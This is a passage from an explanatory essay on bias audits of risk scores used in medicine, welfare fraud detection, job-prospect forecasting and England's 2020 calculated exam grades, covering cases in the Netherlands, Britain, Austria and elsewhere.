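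A score can predict an outcome well and still be a poor measure of what doctors want to know, as with medical spending. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad lung formula that used the same normal value for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted death within ten years better than either serious formula, scoring 0.79 against 0.60 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. This is probably because lungs weaken with age, so an unadjusted result partly reflects how old someone is.

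By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung and kidney function, heart disease and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in their scores for chest surgery and fracture risk because removing it would have made the scores too inaccurate for underserved groups. Patients are more comfortable with the use of race than many doctors are. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and other researchers found that 75% were comfortable with a medical calculator using race, compared with 47% for postcode.

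### What recent audits found

Audits of clinical scores by race or income are still uncommon. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) found that none of 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19 evaluated a fairness measure. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a count of studies on software that supports surgical decisions, in which five of 84 included any analysis of equity.

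Existing audits have mixed results. In one favourable case, *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (2025) tested three models for detecting a rare heart disease in 3,416 patients with heart failure. The disease affected 19% of black patients, compared with 3 to 5% of patients in other groups. By the study's standard for false negatives, none of the models missed a disproportionate number of cases among black patients. However, only 177 patients had the disease, so the error rates for each group are based on few cases.

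European doctors use SCORE2 to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease over ten years. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the score to the average risk in each, but an average that is accurate for a whole country can still be wrong for particular groups within it. Dutch studies found that the score performs worse for poorer people and for those of non-Dutch origin, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025).

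Whether a model is judged biased can also depend on the measure used, as it did with COMPAS. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) describes a comparison of four models that predicted which of 112,077 bowel cancer patients would return to hospital after surgery. False positive and false negative rates differed significantly between racial groups in all four models, but the models passed a test that compared how often black and white patients received a favourable prediction.

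Even a model's overall accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluates a warning score that hundreds of American hospitals use for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 227,091 hospital stays, the score produced many false alarms, and its accuracy varied widely between four health systems. A hospital therefore has to test such a score on its own patients, group by group, to know how well it works for them.

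## 2013 to 2026: fraud and job-prospect scores in public benefits

A benefits office can check a fraud score only by investigating the claim, and it mostly investigates people it already suspects. Even then, its records may not distinguish a parent who misread a form from a person who lied on it. That matters because fraud is rarer than error and hard to measure. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), an investigation by a group of journalists, consulting firms have put welfare fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors estimate 0.2 to 0.4%.

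### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their claims later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check before paying. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. Employees drew up a list of indicators and gave the model thousands of claims that colleagues had already judged correct or incorrect. The model weighted each indicator by how well it separated correct claims from incorrect ones, then gave every claim a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Each month the office selected as many of the highest-scoring claims as its staff could check.

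One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The office included the indicator because a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and because staff had found that claimants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Fraud by a gang requires investigation, but people who struggle with a form need help with it. The model could not distinguish fraud from mistakes because its label recorded only that a claim was wrong.

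The indicator's weight in the model fell over the years. A check that found a correct claim gave the model a new example to learn from, unlike a police patrol that finds no crime. As the model received more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, the difference shrank. The ministry thinks that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, may also have helped. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

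Nationality also entered the model in another way. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) disclosed that the model used the age of a person's citizen service number. According to the model's documentation, this was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

According to the same letter, staff manually checked about 79,000 people the model had selected between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the ministry could not rule out bias. It also pointed out that nationality alone could never cause a claim to be selected. The same is true of most features in a model that uses many, and nationality could still raise a claim's score enough for it to be selected.

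### What the law and the officials did

Selection by the model delayed a payment, sometimes by months, but did not decide anyone's entitlement. The staff who checked a claim saw neither the score nor the reason for the check. Most of the financial damage came from how they handled the claims. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that it could stop and reclaim the whole benefit if a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Staff also lost documents that parents had sent in. Suppose a parent received €12,000 in benefit, owed €1,000 of the childcare costs herself and could prove that she had paid €900. She could owe the full €12,000, whereas under a proportionate rule she would have lost only a small part of it.

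A tax authority team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud. When it suspected a childminding agency, officials could stop payments to all the parents who used it. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the risk model played no part in these investigations. Four months later it admitted that a screening team that helped start them had received the model's scores and could pass them on. The tax authority had also used the scores in terrorism financing cases.

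The Dutch data protection authority examined how the office used nationality. Its report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which came out in July 2020, found three violations:

- The office kept records of the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need.
- It used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, although a less intrusive method would have served.
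- It used nationality to search for organised fraud, also without needing to.

The regulator called the last two discriminatory, because the difference in treatment was out of proportion to its purpose. The tax authority had told the regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the trade magazine Computable.

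A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority and ministers, as well as parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the strict reading of it. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

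About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. Compensation paid by the end of 2025 came to over €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Recognised victims received about €40,400 on average, which implies there were roughly 42,000 of them. About 60% received the minimum of €30,000.

It is unclear how many of these parents the model had selected. The 79,000 people in the ministry's analysis include recipients of rent benefit, and the office identified many victims through group investigations. The model made some people much more likely to be checked, and it discriminated by nationality in doing so. A check would have done far less harm if the law had let officials demand only a small repayment for a small mistake.

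Australia's Robodebt scheme did such harm without learning from data. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared what benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, spreading that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Robodebt had no training data or labels, so an audit for biased records would have had nothing to examine. Its error was averaging income, which gave wrong results for people with uneven earnings.

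### SyRI and the right to privacy

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from several government bodies to list people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Agencies used it from 2014 to 2020 and only in particular neighbourhoods, often ones where many residents had a migration background (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*). In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled the system unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*). The case ended SyRI's use and did not depend on proof of discrimination.

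The government had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion into private life. An agency that hides its model makes it harder for people to get the figures they need to prove indirect discrimination, but under this reasoning the secrecy also strengthens their argument that the agency has interfered with private life without adequate safeguards. The court did not decide whether SyRI was biased. Its ruling covered only the legislation behind SyRI, not every fraud score, and Rotterdam went on using its own model for another year.

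Other Dutch agencies also did not disclose their methods. The student finance agency scored students for fraud risk from 2011 to 2023. Van Schie and colleagues cite a group of lawyers who reported that 97% of their 397 clients accused of student finance fraud had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused, but a share that high was a good reason to examine the agency's files.

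### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

Outsiders know much more about Rotterdam's model because Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, the code that built it and its training data. The journalists had sent more than 100 requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam agreed to share the code. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it accidentally left the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the same file.

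From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, how often she had emailed the city and whether she played sport. Caseworkers' opinions were also inputs, such as comments on appearance and on a person's ability to influence others. A caseworker might note that someone seemed to have low self-esteem in order to get her help, but the note could raise her fraud score. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments on "attitude" about people with poor Dutch, and in one of the journalists' tests the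 lack of a comment slightly raised the score.

The model turned these inputs into a score by combining numbers from 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether she is female, and the results determine its number. The fitting procedure builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike the St George's program, such a model has no single penalty for being a woman that an auditor could look up, because the effect of a person's sex depends on the results of the other tests.

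The labels came from the city's past investigations, and "fraud" covered both deliberate violations and honest mistakes. Investigators had found people through random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. This mix of methods alone can create a false pattern. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but tips uncover a violation in half of all cases and campaigns in a fifth. If most of the women in the files came from tips and most of the men from campaigns, the model would wrongly rate women as riskier.

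The records also represented the city's welfare recipients poorly. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample. A representative data set of that size would have included about 880 people under 27, but the training data had 52. Age was still the most important input by far, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. If that means it found 50% more violations, then 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations rather than 210, and the other 685 would find nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the city's performance chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but 105 extra violations, many of them mistakes rather than fraud, are a small gain for an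 intrusion on this scale.

### Scoring everyone twice

The journalists tested the model much as Collier had tested the program at St George's, but on everyone in the training data at once. They made two copies of the data, marked every person as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original data.

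Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When the journalists changed all the language entries together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When they combined several changes, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Comparing these results with the unaltered records shows that a simple count by group would have overstated the effect of parenthood and understated that of sex. Parents were about 1.7 times as common above the line as in the file as a whole. But when the journalists changed every record to that of a parent with one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from facts that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's actual scores averaged only 0.01 more than men's, but changing sex alone produced a gap of almost 0.02.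 Other facts about the women in the file, perhaps better Dutch, had offset about half of the penalty.

Of the model's inputs, the 20 or so on language came closest to recording ethnicity. The city concluded that language was an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, although it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The Dutch human rights institute has also found that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. However, the proxy did not affect all minorities alike, since people recorded as speaking Turkish were underrepresented among the high scores.

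Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen the bias by comparing its list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare. Officials had long scrutinised the family lives of single and migrant mothers, and the list included partners, children and language courses. This comparison would have taken little effort and might have stopped the model before it harmed anyone. But someone had to run the model to discover the low scores of Turkish speakers and how other inputs masked the penalty for women.

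The journalists acknowledged several limits to their test. The city did not give them the fraud labels, so they could not calculate how often the model was wrong about women or migrants. If young people did break the rules more often, a fair model would also give them higher scores. Changing one entry in a record can produce a very rare combination, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. Because the training data contained too many violations and too few young people, the ratios would probably differ among the city's actual welfare recipients. The journalists got mostly similar results from an artificial set of records, but they had designed it to resemble the training data.

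The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The model's code already contained a script to check whether the top tenth included too many people of one sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it.

### Austria's forecast of job prospects

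Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to score jobseekers to allocate support, not to detect fraud. Its model estimated their chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. The high group had at least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven months. The low group had less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years, and everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS intended to concentrate its more expensive training on the middle group, where it expected the money to make the most difference.

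The model used sex and care obligations, among other facts, and counted care obligations only against women. In the only version of the formula its designers published, in 2018, being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the logarithm of the odds of finding work, and caring for someone subtracted another 0.15. If a man had a 70% chance of finding work (odds of 2.33 to 1), a woman with the same record would have a 67% chance (2.03 to 1). If she also looked after a child, her chance would fall to 64% (1.75 to 1), below the line for the high group.

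The designers argued that the formula described the labour market as it was. In the records, mothers found work less often but fathers had no such disadvantage, so a formula that ignored this would have overstated women's chances. This argument justifies the forecast, and COMPAS scores were less accurate for women because they ignored sex. But mothers may find work less often partly because employers discriminate against them, and the formula turned the effects of any such discrimination into lower scores for mothers.

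Whether the score harms the woman in the example depends on how the AMS uses it. She would move from the high group to the middle one and so qualify for more training. A woman just above the 25% line could fall into the low group for the same reasons and lose access to that training. The AMS could have kept the forecast and given the most help to people with the lowest scores. Its actual plan also risked a feedback loop, because people who got less training would have had worse chances of finding work.

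The plan never went beyond trials. The Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a court lifted the ban that December, and in 2023 the country's highest administrative court sent the case back for a new decision. As with SyRI, the main legal dispute was about privacy and automated decisions, not about whether the state may repeat employers' preferences in a score.

### France, Sweden and Denmark

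Since about 2010, France's family benefits agency has scored households on the risk that it has overpaid them. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of earlier versions, in which low income and unemployment raised the score. Poor households often claim benefits that depend on changing incomes, so they have more chances to make a mistake. A model that predicts overpayment will therefore give them higher scores even if they are no less honest than anyone else. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system.

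Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Journalists obtained the results of investigations as well as the scores, so they could calculate how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, which the Rotterdam data did not allow. In 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others.

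Denmark's benefits authority has a data-mining unit that combines records, such as those of children's travel, with guesses about who lives as a couple. Its head, Annika Jacobsen, told reporters, "I am here to catch cheaters", and asked whether it was really a violation for a citizen to be "in the stomach of the machine". Lighthouse Reports found that Copenhagen chose to investigate further only 13% of the cases the unit flagged. The city's staff deserve credit for this screening, but the unit's software and analysts had still flagged many people whose cases the city did not think worth pursuing.

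The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline for meeting the duties this brings to 2 December 2027.

### Britain's published figures

The British government has published unusually detailed results for a fraud model it uses, though it keeps the model's design secret. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the model to assess requests for advances, which support people until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. An official reviews each request the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay. As safeguards, the official does not know that the model chose the case, and the department mixes in some low-risk requests at random. People who pass this review wait a median of one extra day.

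DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness from April 2024 to March 2025. It found the model 2.9 times as effective as random selection, far better than Rotterdam's. The table shows how often the model referred people in each group, and how often those referrals were correct, relative to a comparison group. The department counts a referral as correct if an official refused the advance, but a refusal does not prove fraud.

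| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model failed most plainly on people aged 55 to 65. It referred them almost three times as often, and those referrals were correct much less often. The department has promised to retrain the model.

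The result for non-UK nationals resembles the COMPAS dispute. Referrals were correct about as often for them as for British claimants, which is the kind of equality that Northpointe defended. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often and was no more often right, so the share of all applicants it wrongly flagged was at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as for British claimants.

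The department regards a result as good if both figures lie on the same side of 1, and on this test the model treats couples well. That verdict is hard to accept because couples were referred nearly as often as single people, but their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. If officials refused 40% of the single people referred to them, for example, they would have refused fewer than 10% of the couples, and the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of couples than of single people.

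The department also played down the figure for nationality by stating that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, although the Act's definition of race includes it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had treated nationality as protected, along with age, disability and marital status, and had found significant disparities for all four. The head of Universal Credit has defended such differences by saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters", according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove. A fraud model must distinguish between claims, but that does not excuse distinctions that make its referrals less accurate, as the ones for older people and couples appear to.

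In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concluded that citizens of the EU and certain neighbouring countries faced no increased risk of disadvantage, relying partly on classified information that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. But a model that does not use nationality can still refer foreign nationals more often, as the department's figures show. Those figures cover all foreign nationals together, so they do not prove the IMA wrong about EU citizens.

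The department is now extending this approach to people who already receive Universal Credit. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing claims for fraud and error. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people about their reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), and expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. The department again says that staff will make every decision, but this protects claimants only as far as staff are able and willing to disagree with the selection.

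## 2020: the exam grades calculated for England

In August 2020, a formula set the A-level grades of about 275,000 students in England, whereas the benefits models had only selected claims for officials to check. The formula relied mainly on the exam results of earlier students at the same school. Those results were accurate, but people disputed whether they should be used to set other students' grades.

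### What the minister asked for

English students take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and A-level grades decide most university places. In March 2020 the government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled that summer's exams, which over a million students were due to sit. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, decided against postponing them because nobody knew when exams would be safe and late results would disrupt the next school year.

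Williamson (2020), in *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades based on teachers' judgements and other evidence. As far as possible, the distribution of grades was to follow "a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal if the process had used the wrong data or misapplied the rules, but they could not appeal against a teacher's judgement of their ability. Those who thought they would have done better in an exam could sit one later.

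Ofqual's first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual acknowledged in its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), that grading many students too low would do more harm than grading them too high. It still decided against general leniency, because inflated grades would lose credibility and disadvantage students from other years who competed for the same places.

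### Why Ofqual did not simply use teachers' grades

For every subject, schools submitted the grade each student would most likely have received and a ranking of the students. Ofqual trusted the rankings more. In earlier research, about half of teachers' forecasts had been right, a third too high and a sixth too low. But the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.76 to 0.85, so teachers were fairly good at putting students in order.

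Of the grades that teachers submitted in 2020, 37.7% were A or A*, compared with 25.2% of grades in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day.

Even careful forecasts can add up to too many high grades. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. The best forecast for each student is a B, but on average only six of the ten would get one. An exam would show which students get Cs. Without an exam, any method that restores the expected total has to lower four students' grades, with no way to tell whether those four would have got Cs.

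Schools also differed in how generous they were. Accepting their grades unchanged would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict.

### The calculation

For each subject at each school, the exam boards first worked out what share of recent students had achieved each grade or better. For A levels they normally used three years of results. They then adjusted these shares if this year's students had better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors:

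P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of past students at the school who got the grade or better, p is the share that national data would predict from those students' GCSE results, and q is the same prediction for this year's students. The factor r is the share of past students or of this year's students with usable GCSE results, whichever is lower, so it reduces the adjustment when results are missing.

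In Ofqual's example, 6 of a school's 89 past students (6.7%) had an A*. The share predicted from GCSE results was 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the school's 35 students in 2020. The model multiplied the 1.3-point difference by a weight, r, of 0.89 and added the result to 6.7%, giving 7.9%. That is 2.8 students out of 35, so the top three in the teachers' ranking provisionally got an A*. Four of the 89 past students had failed, and the adjusted share of failures came to one student in 2020. The student ranked 35th therefore provisionally failed, whatever grade the teachers had submitted.

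Finally, the boards converted each student's position into a mark and set grade boundaries so that the national total for each grade came close to the prediction. This could move students near a boundary up or down a grade.

In large groups, teachers' grades had no effect beyond the ranking. Ofqual considered the statistics too weak for small groups, so it measured the size of each group by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year, a, and the number in the past data, b:

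n = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

The exam boards used the teachers' grades if n was below 5 and only the calculation if n was above 15. In between, they combined the two. A class of 5 with 15 students in earlier years had an n of 7.5, which gave the teachers' grades 75% of the weight.

### A strong student at a school without top grades

Suppose Amira is one of 20 students taking a subject at a school where none of the last 60 students to take it got an A*. GCSE results are available for all 80 students. Amira's results put her in the top decile nationally, and the other 79 students are in the fifth. In the national table Ofqual used as an illustration, 36.1% of students in the top decile got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth.

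- For past students, the predicted share of A*s is 0.5%.
- For this year's class it is (36.1 + 19 × 0.5)/20, or 2.3%.
- The school's share therefore rises from zero to 1.8%.

That is about a third of one student, which rounds down to none, so Amira cannot provisionally get an A*, even if her teachers predicted one and ranked her first. The final national adjustment could still lift her over the boundary, depending on results in the rest of the country.

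A second student with GCSE results like Amira's would raise the school's A* allowance to 0.7 of a student, which rounds up to one. The A* would go to whichever of the two the teachers ranked higher. In a class of three with nine predecessors, n would be 4.5, and Amira would receive the grade her teachers submitted. If her GCSE results had been average and she had become outstanding since, she would have added nothing to the allowance.

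Based on her GCSE results, Amira had only a 36% chance of an A*, so denying her the grade is defensible as a forecast for one person. But across 100 schools like hers, each with one such student, about 36 of those students would have earned an A* in an exam, and the formula would have given it to none of them before the national adjustment.

### Whose grades fell

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000 grades, and raised 2.2%. It lowered 3.5% by two grades or more. After the calculation, 27.6% of grades were A or above, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019.

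The rise varied by type of school:

| Type of school | A or above in 2019 | Calculated for 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The rule for small groups probably explains much of this, because independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones. Results by subject support that explanation. In Latin, where 72% of schools had a small group, the share of students at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had one, it was 0.5 points higher. Ofqual had foreseen this leniency, but could have offset it nationally only by lowering the grades of students in large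 groups.

In proportion to their 2019 results, independent schools gained 11% and comprehensives 10%, so the gap between them is smaller than it appears in the table. Colleges gained only 1.5%, so their students had the strongest grounds for complaint.

### What Ofqual's tests could detect

Ofqual checked whether gaps between groups of students had grown since 2018 and 2019. The share of grades at A or above rose from 20.0% to 21.0% for the third of students with the lowest socio-economic status, and from 27.6% to 28.3% for the highest third. For students eligible for free school meals, the share fell from 18.1% to 18.0%, while for other students it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. This gap of 7.1 percentage points was wider than the 6.7-point gap in 2018.

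After allowing for GCSE results and other characteristics, Ofqual found only one change above its threshold for importance: boys lost a small advantage over comparable girls. It concluded there was no evidence of bias.

This is good evidence that the calculation did not greatly widen the average gaps between these groups. However, a formula that carries each school's past results forward tends to preserve existing gaps, so it was likely to pass a check for wider ones. The averages also cannot show what happened to unusually able students at schools with poor results.

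Ofqual had estimated the formula's accuracy by using it to predict the 2019 grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students at schools with at least ten entries in the subject within one grade of their real result. But a student can lose a university place over one grade. The test also ranked students by their actual 2019 exam marks, whereas teachers in 2020 had no exam marks to rank students by, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

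Ofqual pointed out that exams are imprecise too. The formula predicted the exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. That comparison assumed that teachers had ranked their students perfectly. A second examiner can also correct a marking error by rereading the script, which was impossible in 2020 because students had not sat the exams.

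### Withdrawal and grade inflation

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, and many protested. On 17 August Ofqual and the government stopped using the calculated grades as the sole basis for results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student instead got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to the GCSE results published on 20 August.

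This restored the grades that the formula had taken away but left the differences between generous and strict schools in place. Stacey (2020), in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, reported that the share of A-level grades at A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points overall, and the share of GCSE grades at 4 or above by 9 points.

Grade inflation continued after the summer of 2020. In December, Ofqual (2020) planned to give the 2021 exams a grade distribution very similar to that of 2020, so that the next students would not lose out because of the pandemic. The government then cancelled those exams too, and teachers set the grades. The share of A-level grades at A or above in England reached about 44%. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual brought the share back close to its 2019 level by 2023.

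### National comparability against individual merit

Ofqual could fairly claim to have done most of what the minister asked. Overall results stayed much closer to those of 2019 than teachers' grades would have, and a school could not raise its results by grading generously, except in small groups. Teachers' grades also carried a risk of bias. In the research that Ofqual reviewed, teachers tended to overpredict results more for disadvantaged students than for others, but among high achievers they overpredicted less for disadvantaged students. Other effects, such as those of sex and age, were small and varied by subject.

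The formula could not correct a teacher's bias between students in the same class, because it never changed their ranking. Ofqual considered adjusting grades by ethnicity, sex or social background to reproduce earlier gaps. It rejected the idea because it could not measure the bias at each school and would have had to rank some students above others based on their group.

Critics rightly objected that nobody should get a lower grade because of how earlier students at the same school had done. Ofqual also uses past results in a normal year, when exam boards set grade boundaries partly by predicting how the national cohort will perform, but each student's own exam script determines which side of the boundary she falls on. In 2020, students in large groups competed with their classmates for a limited number of each grade, set largely by their school's past results, so the grades depended much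 more on other people's performance.

The formula was designed to keep grades comparable between years and between schools. It accounted for the quality of a student's work only through her rank, which makes it a case of omitted payoff bias. It also had no term for a school's recent improvement, so schools that really had improved got no credit for it. Ofqual left improvement out because past trends were a poor guide, since only 0.8% of schools had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016.

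Students had little chance to challenge the results. Ofqual withheld the precise details of the model until results day so that schools could not work out their grades early (Ofqual, *Letter to heads of centre*, 2020). Under Williamson's direction, an appeal would not help a student like Amira if the exam boards had used the right data and followed the rules. She could still sit the exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses had begun.

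## 2021 to 2025: Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam was far more open than Ofqual about how its model worked. The model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for city staff to investigate. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. By then it had chosen a definition of fairness, tested the model against it, and found and corrected a bias. It was about to try the corrected model on real applicants.

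Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by several news organisations, traces the design back to 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

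The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It also wanted a model that did better than its caseworkers and was not biased against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, since people who receive too much benefit have to repay the excess. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

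### How Smart Check scored an application

The final model used 15 features, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes.

They chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it builds up its predictions from many small decision trees, but in its simplest form each tree looks at only one feature. The trees for a feature add up to a curve, f, which gives the number of points for each value of that feature. The points determine the score s:

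log(s/(1 − s)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting value and the x's are the applicant's 15 features. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, or a total of about 0.24 points. Suppose an applicant gets 0.3 points for earlier benefits, 0.2 for having several addresses and −0.1 for her savings, and everything else adds up to zero. Her total is 0.4 and her score is 0.60, so she is flagged. Without the points for addresses, her score would be 0.55 and she would pass. An official can therefore see which fact made the difference, which was much harder with Rotterdam's model. But the curve doesn't show why people with several addresses had more problems in the past, or whether they are more often migrants.

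The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' audit, identifies two weaknesses in these records. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned any prejudice the caseworkers had.

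### Four measures of the same model

The audit compared the first version of the model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch figure divided by Dutch figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

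The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, with the size of the bias ranging from 29% to 70%. The false discovery rate showed bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the person was Dutch. A defender of the model could have quoted that figure alone, much as Northpointe did for COMPAS.

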